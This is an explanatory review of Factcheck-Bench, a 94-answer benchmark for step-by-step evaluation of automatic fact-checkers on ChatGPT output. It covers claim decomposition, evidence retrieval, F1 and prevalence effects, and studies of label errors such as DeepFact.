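# Factcheck-Bench: testing each step of automatic fact-checking on language-model answers

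## What an automatic fact-checker does and why its steps need separate tests

An automatic fact-checker picks out the factual claims in a text and gives a verdict on each one. A new use for these programs is checking the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluent answers on almost any subject but often get facts wrong. Factcheck-Bench is a collection of 94 ChatGPT answers for testing fact-checkers. Human annotators split the answers into 678 claims and recorded the right result for each step, from splitting sentences to correcting the answer.

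Thirteen researchers made the benchmark, with Yuxia Wang of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi as first author and co-authors at universities in Europe and the United States. The first version, *Factcheck-GPT* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), appeared in November 2023, and the code repository still has that title. A year later, *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) renamed the dataset and kept "Factcheck-GPT" for a fact-checking system that the team had built along the same steps, though one table in the published paper still lists the dataset as Factcheck-GPT. Citations can also differ on the venue. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive, lists *Factcheck-Bench* under the Findings of EMNLP 2024, while the paper's own header misprints the conference as EACL.

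### Answers without an answer key

Older tests of machine-written text usually compared it with another text, such as the source document for a summary. For a short factual statement, a program can match words against a reference or measure how close the two are in meaning. These methods don't work for long answers on open topics because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no single reference answer exists. For example, their data include a question about how to play an E major chord on a guitar, which has many correct answers. Word matching might give a low score to a correct reply that is worded differently from the reference, or a high score to one that gets a single fret wrong.

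Grading the whole answer as right or wrong does not help much either. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and found about 4.4 separate pieces of information in each sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of those pieces but not others.

Fact-checkers for language models therefore work on atomic claims, each a statement of one fact that a person could check separately. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, breaks a text into such claims and checks each against a chosen knowledge source (Wikipedia in their experiments). A text's score is the fraction of its claims that the source supports, so a biography with 18 of its 30 claims supported scores 0.60. The method assumes that every claim counts equally and that the source does not contradict itself.

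*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of text: general knowledge questions, computer code, arithmetic and citations of scientific papers, with a different tool for each. For knowledge questions, ChatGPT extracts claims of at most 15 words, a language model writes two search queries per claim, Google returns snippets, and the model then labels the claim true or false.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It also splits an answer into single facts and looks them up with Google, using GPT-3.5-turbo, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination tests. SAFE labels each fact "Supported" or "Not Supported", according to *FactAlign* (2024), which used a variant of SAFE to score its own trained models.

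### Wrong verdicts with no known cause

All of these systems work in steps, and a mistake at any step can lead to a wrong final verdict. Chern and colleagues give examples from FacTool. When it checked the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, the search returned enough evidence, but GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion from it. Another claim, that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies, was too vague to have one answer. A better search engine would have fixed neither error, but no one could tell that from a results table that showed only the two wrong verdicts.

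Factcheck-Bench addresses this problem. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations compared a system's final verdicts with human labels without examining the steps that led to them. This is slightly overstated for FacTool, because Chern and colleagues did test claim extraction separately, comparing the claims that three models extracted from 100 news summaries with claims that people had written. (They also describe extraction as part of the system, whereas Wang and colleagues say that users must supply FacTool with ready-made claims.) However, the separate test is of limited use because the verdict test on knowledge questions used 50 different texts, so extraction errors in the first test can't explain wrong verdicts in the second.

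An average over many verdicts can hide even more errors than a single verdict does. The main accuracy test in Min and colleagues compared a language model's automatic score with its human score, both averaged over many biographies. If a checker wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones, the errors cancel and the two scores match. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than another combination of methods, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. The other combination's errors largely cancelled out, so its score was closer to the human score for two of the three models studied. Min and colleagues report this and give results for individual judgments in an appendix.

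The same difficulty arises when someone replaces one part of a fact-checker. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia retriever to save money, and found that the counts of supported and unsupported facts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. These correlations are reassuring about the counts, but they don't show whether the two versions rejected the same facts.

*OpenFactCheck* (2024), a later project that shares authors with Factcheck-Bench, used the benchmark as one of four test sets but did not use its step-by-step labels. It scored only final verdicts and left the intermediate steps to future updates.

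### The eight steps

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier systems and datasets and divided the work into eight steps:

1. Decomposition splits the answer into sentences and the sentences into atomic claims, without losing or distorting information.
2. Decontextualization rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Nobody can check "It does not have a king" before "it" becomes "Canada".
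3. Check-worthiness separates factual claims that need checking from opinions, from questions and exclamations, from remarks such as a chatbot's disclaimer, and from common knowledge as obvious as the sun rising in the east.
4. Evidence retrieval collects passages that bear on the claim. They can come from a search engine, from a closed collection such as Wikipedia or from a language model's own memory; the benchmark uses Google.
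5. Stance detection labels the relation of each passage to the claim: it supports the claim, partially supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant.
6. Determining correction weighs all the passages together and gives the verdict, which is true, false or not enough evidence. A false claim goes on to the next step.
7. Editing deletes the false claim, or deletes or replaces the part of it that is wrong.
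8. Revision puts the claims back together in their original order, opinions included, and removes repetition so that the answer reads well.

The 2023 version of the paper listed seven steps because it treated editing and revision as one. The exact number matters little, since a working system can merge steps, such as decomposition and decontextualization, and researchers can still compare the merged output with the human labels. The process is divided finely so that most systems will produce at least one output that the benchmark has a label for.

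The scheme checks claims one at a time, so it cannot detect that a recipe's steps are in the wrong order when each step is correct by itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### One answer, from question to verdicts

The paper illustrates the scheme with the question "Who is the king of Canada?" The model's answer has five sentences, the first of which is a disclaimer about having no access to recent events. According to the other four, Canada is a constitutional monarchy and so has no king; Queen Elizabeth II was head of "the Republic of Canada" in 2021 and also reigned over 15 other Commonwealth realms; she has been head of state for 20 years; and she is arguably the most popular monarch in Canadian history and has a place in Canada's Walk of Fame among many other prominent people.

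The disclaimer is dropped, and the remaining four sentences yield nine claims. Splitting the sentences at commas isn't enough to extract them all. "Canada is a republic" appears only inside the phrase "the Republic of Canada", so a checker that looked at whole sentences could easily miss it. The words "as such" imply a reason, which the example spells out as a general claim that constitutional monarchies do not have a king. "15 other realms" makes no sense alone, so the claim becomes "15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada".

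Two of the nine need no checking. One, that Elizabeth II is the most popular monarch, is an opinion. The other, that many prominent people are in the Walk of Fame, is a factual claim, but Wang and colleagues do not consider it worth checking. Each of the other seven gets five passages of evidence from Google.

| Claim | Stance of the five passages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Canada is a constitutional monarchy | 4 support, 1 irrelevant | True |
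| Constitutional monarchies do not have a king | 3 refute, 2 irrelevant | False |
| Canada is a republic | 5 refute | False |
| The head of Canada in 2021 was Elizabeth II | 1 supports, 2 partially support, 2 irrelevant | True |
| Elizabeth II was queen of 15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada | 1 supports, 2 partially support, 2 irrelevant | True |
| Elizabeth II has been head of state of Canada for 20 years | 1 partially supports, 2 refute, 2 irrelevant | False, after further search |
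| Elizabeth II has a place in Canada's Walk of Fame | 5 irrelevant | False, after further search |

Five passages were not enough to settle either claim in the last two rows. The evidence on the 20 years conflicted, and there was no relevant evidence on the Walk of Fame. Both claims needed another search before they got a verdict. An automatic system that stops after five passages and must answer true or false would have to guess about the Walk of Fame, and if it guessed wrong, the error would come from retrieval.

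Suppose now that a checker finds nothing wrong with the sentence about the Republic of Canada. It may never have extracted the claim that Canada is a republic. It may have extracted the claim and found no useful passages, or found five passages that refute it and misread them. From the final verdict these cases look alike. With a human label for each step, one can tell them apart. (The verdicts concern the claims and nothing else, incidentally. The claim about 2021 counts as true although it does not tell the person who asked who the king is.)

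### Precision, recall, F1 and prevalence

To compare verdicts with human labels, researchers mostly use precision, recall and F1. Take a test set of 100 claims, 20 of them false. The share of false claims is the prevalence, here 20%. A checker marks 25 claims as false, and 15 of those really are false. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its recall is the share of the false claims that it catches, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

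F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A checker that marked all 100 claims as false would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33.

The F1 of 0.67 is the false-claim F1, which treats "false" as the class to be found. F1 can also be calculated for "true". The checker above passes 75 claims as true, 70 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.93. Its recall is 70 out of 80, or 0.88, and its true-claim F1 is 0.90, which sounds much better than 0.67 even though the checker and the claims are the same. A program that called every claim true would have a true-claim F1 of 0.89 and a false-claim F1 of zero, because it would not catch a single error.

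So it matters whether a published F1 is for true or false claims. Chern and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for FacTool with GPT-4 on true claims from knowledge questions. From their published results, I calculate an F1 of about 0.71 for false claims.

The false-claim F1 also depends on how common false claims are in the test set. The checker in the example catches three out of four false claims and wrongly flags one out of eight true ones. At the same rates, its false-claim F1 would rise to 0.82 on a set with 60 false claims in 100. On a set with only 4 false claims in 100, it would catch 3 of them and raise 12 false alarms, and its score would fall to 0.32. A low false-claim F1 can therefore reflect a poor checker, a test set with few false claims, or both.

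## How the 94 answers were chosen and labelled, and how far the labels can be trusted

Wang and colleagues wanted answers that contained many factual statements, some of them wrong. Labelling an answer took 15 to 30 minutes even with special software, so they could label only about a hundred and did not want to spend that time on answers with nothing to correct. They kept 94 of the 1,136 question-answer pairs they started with.

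### Choosing the answers

Forty-five of the pairs came from known chatbot failures. The team found 23 on social media, in web articles and in research papers. They thought up the other 22 questions themselves, based on their own use of ChatGPT, and checked by hand that each answer contained something false. They left out failures in reasoning, mathematics and coding, biased answers, and anything that made sense only as part of a longer conversation.

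The other 1,091 questions came from two of the eight categories in Dolly-15k, a collection of about 15,000 prompts and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Closed questions come with a Wikipedia paragraph and have one correct answer, while open questions often have several. ChatGPT answered both kinds without seeing any paragraph. The team dropped answers of fewer than 200 characters and used a language model to compare the rest with the employees' answers. They kept only the answers that differed a good deal in meaning from the employees' (a cosine similarity of 0.5 or less), assuming these were more likely to contain errors.

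The last filter was an automatic fact-check with FActScore, using five passages from Google per claim instead of Wikipedia. The team kept Dolly answers that scored below 0.2, which means that FActScore found support for fewer than one in five of their claims. Only 70 of the 1,091 answers scored this low. The team included the 45 known failures regardless of score.

| Source | Before the FActScore filter | Collected | In the benchmark | With factual errors |
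|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures and in-house questions | 45 | 45 | 39 | 38 |
| Dolly-15k, closed questions | 563 | 33 | 30 | 16 |
| Dolly-15k, open questions | 528 | 37 | 25 | 8 |
| All | 1,136 | 115 | 94 | 61 |

(The last column adds up to 62, but Wang and colleagues give the total as 61. Their own table also has 35 collected open questions where their text has 37, and only 37 fits the total of 115.)

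The team removed 21 of the 115 questions. Before labelling, they cut one that was very similar to another and four that ChatGPT could not answer without current information, such as which language model has the most parameters. That left 110. During labelling they removed 16 more, mostly because the questions had no standard correct answer. Seven of the 16 involved a procedure, six were not factual questions, one was a riddle, one had a broken answer, and the annotators disagreed too strongly on one. Open questions were removed most often, 12 of 37 in total. Wang and colleagues say that procedures and riddles need checking too, but that current fact-checkers deal only with facts.

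### What the selection does to the test

A dataset full of known failures is not a fair sample of what ChatGPT writes. Wang and colleagues reply that the benchmark tests fact-checkers, not ChatGPT, so it needs hard claims. If most of the claims were true and easy to verify, the benchmark would do little to separate good checkers from bad ones.

This is a good reply as far as the number of false claims goes. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a cheaper fact-checker, cites an average of 5% to 10% false claims when GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 answer general-knowledge questions. At 5%, a set of 661 check-worthy claims would contain about 33 false ones, too few to compare checkers. Factcheck-Bench has 159, or 24%.

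However, scores from such a set do not carry over to ordinary use, because the F1 for false claims falls as false claims become rarer. The imaginary checker from the earlier example would score 0.70 at the benchmark's rate of 24% false claims, but only 0.36 if 5% were false.

The automatic filter causes a different problem, because it was not very good at finding false answers. It picked answers in which it could support almost nothing, but human annotators found errors in only 24 of the 55 Dolly answers in the benchmark. Most of the other 31 were correct, so the filter must have missed the right passages or misread them. The true claims in these answers are probably harder to verify than true claims in general, since easy ones would have raised the score and kept the answer out. A checker that works much like the filter could wrongly reject many of them, and would then score worse on Factcheck-Bench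 than on a random sample of answers.

The selection also limits the kinds of error. Most of the answers with errors come from the in-house group, so the false claims tend to be mistakes that people notice and post online. Some are absurd, such as a sentence calling Donald Trump the second black president, which the annotators deleted. Mistakes that sound right to nearly everyone were less likely to be included, although the Dolly questions may have supplied some. Wrong calculations, faulty code and recipe steps in the wrong order are missing. Almost all the answers come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, so the benchmark can't show whether a checker would catch the mistakes of newer models.

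### How the annotators worked

The team first tried labelling ten answers with no special software. Two people worked on each answer, searched for evidence themselves and typed everything into a structured text file. A 120-word answer with about five bullet points took around an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. Annotators spent most of that time finding evidence, particularly on subjects they did not know, such as the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel. Wang and colleagues also worried that annotators skimming search results would miss the best passages.

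They therefore built a tool that shows the annotator claims and passages prepared by a program, with buttons for the labels. With it, annotating an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. The average answer has about seven claims, so each claim took roughly two to four minutes. In that time an annotator had to check the claim's wording, read five passages, label the stance of each, decide on a verdict and correct the claim if it was false. That is not long, especially since the prepared passages did not settle a third of the claims and the annotator had to search for more.

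Ten people familiar with fact-checking, ranging from master's students to professors, did the labelling. They worked in five pairs, and each pair had 22 answers. The first of three rounds covered decomposition, decontextualization and check-worthiness, the second covered stance, verdicts and corrections to single claims, and the third covered the revised answer.

In each round, the two members of a pair worked separately, then compared results and discussed their differences until they agreed. The second round began only after the pair had finished the first. In the second round, a third person joined the discussion to catch careless mistakes. If the three still could not agree, the team discarded the case.

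Under the written guidelines, annotators who find conflicting evidence weigh the number of passages on each side and the reliability of their sources, and correct the claim only if the evidence against it is stronger. Because a tie leaves the claim unchanged, a doubtful claim is slightly more likely to be labelled true than false, unless the annotator chooses "not enough evidence".

### What the finished dataset contains

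| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers | 94 |
| Sentences | 311, of which 277 contain something to check |
| Atomic claims | 678 |
| Check-worthy claims | 661 (of the rest, 16 are opinions and one is not a claim) |
| Pairs of a claim and a passage | 3,305 (five for each check-worthy claim) |
| Verdicts | 472 true, 159 false, 30 undetermined |

The annotators could not settle the 30 undetermined claims even after searching by hand. Some need expert knowledge, for example about genes or black holes. Others concern private details such as a company's revenue or a person's awards. Later users of the benchmark often drop these claims. Xie and colleagues did so to have only true and false labels, which left 631 claims. Dropping them removes the cases in which a careful checker should report that it cannot settle the claim.

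Wang and colleagues list the dataset's small size as its first limitation and planned to extend it in English, Chinese and Arabic. They also argue that 94 answers are enough for a preliminary evaluation. By their estimate, running a fact-checker on 100 answers costs more than $30 to $50 on average, and developers often test on fewer.

For comparing two checkers of similar quality, though, 159 false claims are not many. If one checker catches 80% of them and another 75%, the difference is eight claims. A recall of 0.80 on 159 claims has a margin of error of about 0.06 in either direction, even if every claim is an independent test. They are not independent, because the 159 false claims come from only 53 answers, about three per answer. A checker that misunderstands one topic can miss several at once, so the real margin is wider. (The count of 61 answers with errors is higher than 53, presumably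 because it includes answers in which the annotators could not verify a claim and so changed or deleted it.)

### No measure of agreement

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed before discussing their labels. Researchers usually report this when several people label the same data, because low agreement is a sign that the labels depend on who did the work. The team could have calculated it, since each pair labelled everything separately before comparing. Wang and colleagues say only, in an appendix, that high agreement was hard to reach in the ten-answer trial, especially on splitting sentences, collecting evidence and labelling stance. That trial took place before the tool existed, so agreement may have been better later.

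The discussions must have removed many slips, and the third person probably removed more. But discussion works best on mistakes that only one person makes. Both members of a pair started from the same machine-made claims and read the same five passages, so misleading passages could lead both to the same wrong verdict, with no disagreement to discuss. A high agreement figure would not rule out such shared mistakes.

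### DeepFact's re-examination of the verdicts

The most direct check on the verdicts is *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking in deep research reports, which are long documents that a language model writes after searching the web. The researchers asked doctoral students to check claims in reports on their own specialities. Among the claims they hid some with known answers, most of which they had made by inserting a mistake into a genuine sentence. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly and missed many of the inserted mistakes. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained an inserted mistake, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%.

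Huang and colleagues concluded that one round of expert labelling does not make a reliable answer key, and proposed a procedure called Audit-then-Score. When an automatic checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker has to supply evidence and reasons. An auditor, either a person or another program, compares them with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The checker is scored only after this audit. After three rounds of auditing with better and better checkers, the labels were right for 90.9% of the hidden claims. In the audits, people corrected themselves after seeing a checker's correct verdict in 22.4% of cases, and a wrong verdict misled them in 2.8%.

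The team then tried its own checker on older benchmarks, including a sample of 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench. The checker's verdict differed from the benchmark's label on 36 of them. Members of the team re-labelled these 36 claims without seeing the original labels or the checker's verdicts. They attributed 32 of the disagreements to problems with the benchmark and four to the checker.

Huang and colleagues' count of 32 disputed claims does not match their accuracy figures. They report that the audit raised the checker's estimated accuracy on Factcheck-Bench from 82% to 93%, a gain of 22 claims out of 200. If all 32 disputed claims had counted in the checker's favour, its accuracy would have been 98%. Perhaps the other ten were too ambiguous to count for either side, but Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The share of faulty or unclear labels in the sample is therefore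 11% if one counts 22 claims, or 16% if one counts all 32.

Four of the disputed claims appear in the paper, and they are quite different from one another:

| Claim | Factcheck-Bench | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in *NYSRPA v. Bruen* was seen as a setback for gun rights supporters | True | False |
| Abacus computing doesn't need large amounts of energy | False | True |
| China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s | False | Cannot be verified |
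| Lawson was first established in 1975 | True | False |

The first is a plain labelling error. In *Bruen*, the US Supreme Court struck down New York's restriction on carrying guns, and gun rights supporters celebrated. The abacus claim also looks like an error, since an abacus needs no power. The claim that a sporting record is "remarkable" is an opinion that nobody can prove or disprove, so it should never have reached the verdict step. As for Lawson, the Japanese company dates from 1975, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. If the original answer was about the Japanese company, the annotators' verdict was right and the claim was missing the words "in Japan". An apparently wrong verdict may therefore come from a mistake in decontextualization or in judging check-worthiness, even when people do the work.

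The count itself calls for caution, because the people who re-labelled the claims had built the checker and were arguing that fixed benchmarks are unreliable. They worked without seeing the original labels, which reduces the risk of bias, but they had no written reasons from the original annotators to consider. Factcheck-Bench stores five passages with each claim, but for a third of the claims those passages were not enough to decide. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims that includes the evidence for each label, Huang and colleagues settled 12 of 29 disagreements by reading that evidence, which in those cases did not support the label.

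However, the audit covered only the 36 claims on which the checker and the label disagreed. Some labels on the 164 claims where they agreed could also be wrong.

### Similar problems in related benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 14 datasets, including a sample of 100 items from Factcheck-Bench. They asked only whether a given document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. They first used a language model to filter out statements too vague to verify, which removed about 42% of the material across all the datasets. They then had four language models judge the remaining 1,749 items and picked out 344 in which a model gave apparently sound reasons for contradicting the label.

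Two researchers read each of the 344 disputed items. They agreed on only 52.4% on the first pass, which suggests that disputed cases are hard to label but doesn't show how often people would agree on ordinary ones. They finally judged 117 items to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, and attributed the remaining 68 to model errors. The Factcheck-Bench sample had eight ambiguous items in 100, close to the average of 9%. The published counts do not show how many of the sample's labels were wrong.

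These faults changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine on the original data but fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items. A ranking based on uncorrected labels is therefore unreliable when the scores are close.

Xie and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Factcheck-Bench, reviewed 135 claims that their checker got wrong on three other benchmarks. They attributed 44 of these errors to the datasets. Thirteen of the 44 were not claims (one was just the name Elvis Presley), 20 were vague or subjective, and 11 probably had the wrong label. A single dataset, FELM-WK, accounted for 33 of the 44, including ten of the 11 probable wrong labels. The study is a good reason to check benchmark labels, but it gives no error rate for Factcheck-Bench, which Xie and colleagues used only to tune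 their system.

### How wrong labels affect the scores

Wrong labels harm the false-claim F1 more than the true-claim F1. Suppose that 11% of the 631 true and false labels are wrong, the lower of the two estimates from *DeepFact*, and that the error rate is the same for both labels. Then about 17 of the 159 claims labelled "false" are really true, and about 52 of the 472 labelled "true" are really false.

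A checker that never made a mistake would flag 194 claims as false, but only 142 of them have the label "false". Its precision would be 0.73 and its recall 0.89, giving an F1 of 0.80 on false claims, compared with 0.92 on true claims. It would appear much worse at spotting false claims than at confirming true ones only because there are fewer false claims, so a few dozen wrong labels affect that score more.

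This is only an illustration, because the 11% is uncertain and nobody knows how the mistakes divide between the two groups. But some of the gap between the two scores on Factcheck-Bench could come from the labels.

### An error in a reference correction

The labels also include corrected versions of false claims, and these can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In an example from the appendix of *Factcheck-Bench*, the question is who was the oldest justice on the US Supreme Court in 1980. ChatGPT named William O. Douglas, although it also wrote that he had retired in 1975. The corrected claims name William J. Brennan Jr., who was the oldest, but they also wrongly call Douglas "the oldest serving justice in the history" of the Court.

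By the dates in the list, Douglas was at most 77 when he retired, but Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. was 90 when he left the Court in 1932. The annotator almost certainly meant that Douglas was the longest-serving justice. He served for more than 36 years, longer than any other justice.

The mistake is in the replacement and does not affect the verdict, since ChatGPT's claim that Douglas would have been the oldest justice on the Court in 1980 is false. The replacement also breaks the guidelines, because annotators were supposed to fix the error and add nothing else.

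The slip did affect a later step, however, when Wang and colleagues gave the list to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as a set of true claims and asked them to revise the answer. One of GPT-4's revisions repeated that Douglas had held the record as the oldest serving justice, and the human raters preferred that revision. The annotators' own final answer avoids the problem because it keeps only the sentence about Brennan. One example can't show how common such slips are, but anyone who uses the corrected claims as a reference should read them first.

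### Claims that change with the date

In the Douglas example, ChatGPT wrote that Douglas was still alive in 1980, and the annotators changed this to say that he died in 1980. He died on 19 January, so each statement is correct for part of the year.

Whether a claim is true often depends on when it is checked. In the example about the king of Canada, the claim that Elizabeth II was head of state in 2021 includes a date, so it will always be true. The claim that she "has been the head of state of Canada for 20 years" has no date. It was true for a while in the 1970s, then became false because the number was too low, and since her death in September 2022 it has also been false because she is no longer head of state. Wang and colleagues mark some claims in this example as time-sensitive, but the labels they list for the finished dataset do not include a date on which each verdict was correct.

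The labels become more dated every year because the annotators relied on web pages available in 2023. A checker that searches the live web today can be marked wrong for an answer that is now correct, for example if an office has a new holder or a record has been broken. The team removed four questions that needed current information, which helps, but undated claims in the present tense can appear in an answer to almost any question. Adding the date during decontextualization would solve most of the problem, because a claim like "As of March 2023, X is the head of Y" stays true.

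New evidence can cast doubt on a label even when the facts themselves have not changed. Huang and colleagues give an example from SciFact, which labels as "true" the claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports the claim, but newer studies that followed patients for longer found a modest increase in the risk of cardiovascular disease. If the labels were fixed, a checker that relied on the newer studies would be marked wrong. Under Audit-then-Score, it could challenge the label and, if the auditor agreed, have it changed in the next version of the benchmark.

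## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing which to check

The first three steps turn an answer into a list of claims to check. The search and the verdict depend entirely on this list, so if a false statement is missing from it or has changed in meaning, the error will stay in the answer even when every later step works perfectly.

### From answer to sentences to claims

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for splitting an answer into sentences before splitting those into atomic claims. First, models such as ChatGPT tend to lose or invent information when they split a whole answer at once, and do much better with a single sentence. Second, annotators can compare one sentence with its one to five claims more easily than a long answer with all of its claims. The first reason is plausible, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for it.

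ChatGPT did both splits in one go, which saved time and money. The prompt contained the whole answer and its first sentence, extracted by NLTK, a standard text-processing program. ChatGPT had to break this sentence into independent facts, then find the next sentence and do the same, until the end of the answer. For 105 of the 1,136 answers, it stopped after the first sentence, so the team gave it the rest one sentence at a time. ChatGPT was also better than NLTK at finding where sentences end. For example, it kept literature references whole that NLTK sometimes split.

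The prompt includes three worked examples, all with obvious errors. The first lists Barack Obama and Donald Trump as the two black presidents of the United States, the second is the answer about Justice Douglas, and the third lists four female US presidents. The splits in these examples keep every error, so "Trump was the second black president" becomes a claim word for word. This helps a fact-checker because a model that corrected mistakes while splitting would hide them from the later steps.

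The examples also show how to replace pronouns. A sentence about where "he" was born and where his parents came from becomes three claims that each name Obama. But one claim in the Douglas example still starts with "Therefore", without the sentence that gave the reason.

In a sample output in the appendix, ChatGPT makes the more serious mistake of changing what a sentence means. According to the original answer, "it is generally thought" that the Milky Way produces about one new star a year, but ChatGPT's claim omits those words and states the number as a fact. If the number is wrong but most astronomers believe it, the original sentence could be true and the claim false.

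### No fixed size for an atomic claim

An atomic claim should contain one fact, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as one fact is subjective. A fact-checker could treat the statement that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king as one claim or split it into two. Their own prompt includes the claim "Black president Barack Obama served two terms from 2009 to 2017", which contains at least three facts.

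Under the guidelines, annotators should split a sentence that contains too much information, but not too finely. For example, the date of the Capitol riot, January 6, 2021, stays in one claim instead of being split into day and year. Facts also stay together if they depend strongly on each other and a single passage of evidence would probably mention them all. The right size for a claim therefore depends partly on how other people write about the subject, which the annotator has to guess before seeing any evidence.

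Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, and then into smaller claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for good claims.

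How an answer is split affects its score. Suppose an answer has four claims and the only false one dates the riot to January 6, 2020. Three of the four claims are true, so the answer scores 75%. If a program splits the date into a day and a year, the day is right and the year is wrong, so the same answer has four true claims out of five and scores 80%. Factcheck-Bench has about 2.2 claims per sentence, half as many as the 4.4 that Min and colleagues found in biographies. Biographies may be denser, but different splitting rules could also explain part of the gap. *Core* (2024) and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) both criticize existing systems for leaving open how to split a text.

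A claim that is too large can be accepted on evidence for only some of its parts. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that this was a recurring mistake when a statement with several parts was treated as one unit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, paired with a passage that mentions only that he is the CEO. They don't expect every claim to be truly atomic, so they use the label "partially supports" for such cases.

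### Restoring the missing context

Decontextualization usually means replacing pronouns. If two statements depend on each other in a more complicated way, the guidelines recommend undoing the split and keeping the original text.

A claim can depend on its context even when it has no pronoun to replace. When a claim mentions the "15 other Commonwealth realms" of Elizabeth II, the annotator has to work out which country is left out and either name Canada or add it to the total, making 16. If a program only deleted "other", the claim would have the wrong number, and a good verifier would reject it even though the original statement was correct. Wang and colleagues list implicit claims like this among the limitations of current methods.

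It is also hard to decide how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest asking whether the missing context could change the verdict. In one of their examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand, but a search might find him opposing regulation in health care, and the checker would then call the claim false. But a claim about the court that stopped the Florida recount and helped George W. Bush become president does not need the court's name, because only one court fits that description.

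In their test, a language model adds as much context as possible to a claim. A program then searches for evidence for the original and expanded versions separately and compares the verdicts. They tried this on claims from four extraction methods. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of the claims, based on adding up the relevant categories in their results. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two searches can return different pages even when the added context doesn't matter. Still, the results are evidence that missing context causes some wrong verdicts.

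Factcheck-Bench has no separate score for this step. It contains the annotators' final wording, which already reflects both the splitting and the added context. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) kept the two separate in their dataset and let annotators see each claim with and without the added context.

### How closely ChatGPT matched the annotators

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's claims with the annotators' for the 277 sentences that contain something to check. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences. ChatGPT had more claims than the annotators for 48 of them and fewer for 18.

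For the other 211 sentences, which contain 521 claims, Factcheck-Bench compared the wording claim by claim. The normalised edit distance was 0.11, where 0 means identical text, and the word overlap was 0.88. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is promising at this task.

These figures are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT splits sentences, because the annotators started from ChatGPT's claims and edited them. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may explain the high agreement. The distance of 0.11 mostly measures how much the annotators changed. An annotator who would have split a sentence differently might well accept ChatGPT's split if it looks reasonable.

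Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, show roughly how much people differ when they work independently. For each of 120 comments on news articles, two people from a group of nine extracted the claims separately. The comments had about three claims on average, but the two counts for the same comment differed by about two. The edit similarity between their claims was only 28 out of 100, whereas a distance of 0.11 corresponds to a similarity of 89. The comparison is rough, because the Czech and Slovak score also penalises unequal numbers of claims and some pairs of claims were in different languages. But a language model that compared meaning instead of wording still rated the similarity at only 48.

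The same study found that deciding how many claims to extract is a large part of the difficulty. On another set of 60 comments, the similarity between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's claims and the human ones rose from 41 to 67 when the prompt included the right number of claims. Wang and colleagues compared wording only where ChatGPT and the humans had extracted the same number of claims, so they left out the sentences on which ChatGPT probably did worst.

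Edit distance is also a poor measure of whether a claim is faithful, because deleting "not" or "it is generally thought that" removes only a few words at most but changes the meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson instead ask whether each claim follows from the source and whether the claims together cover everything verifiable in it. They tested four methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims and do most of the scoring.

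| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable information covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

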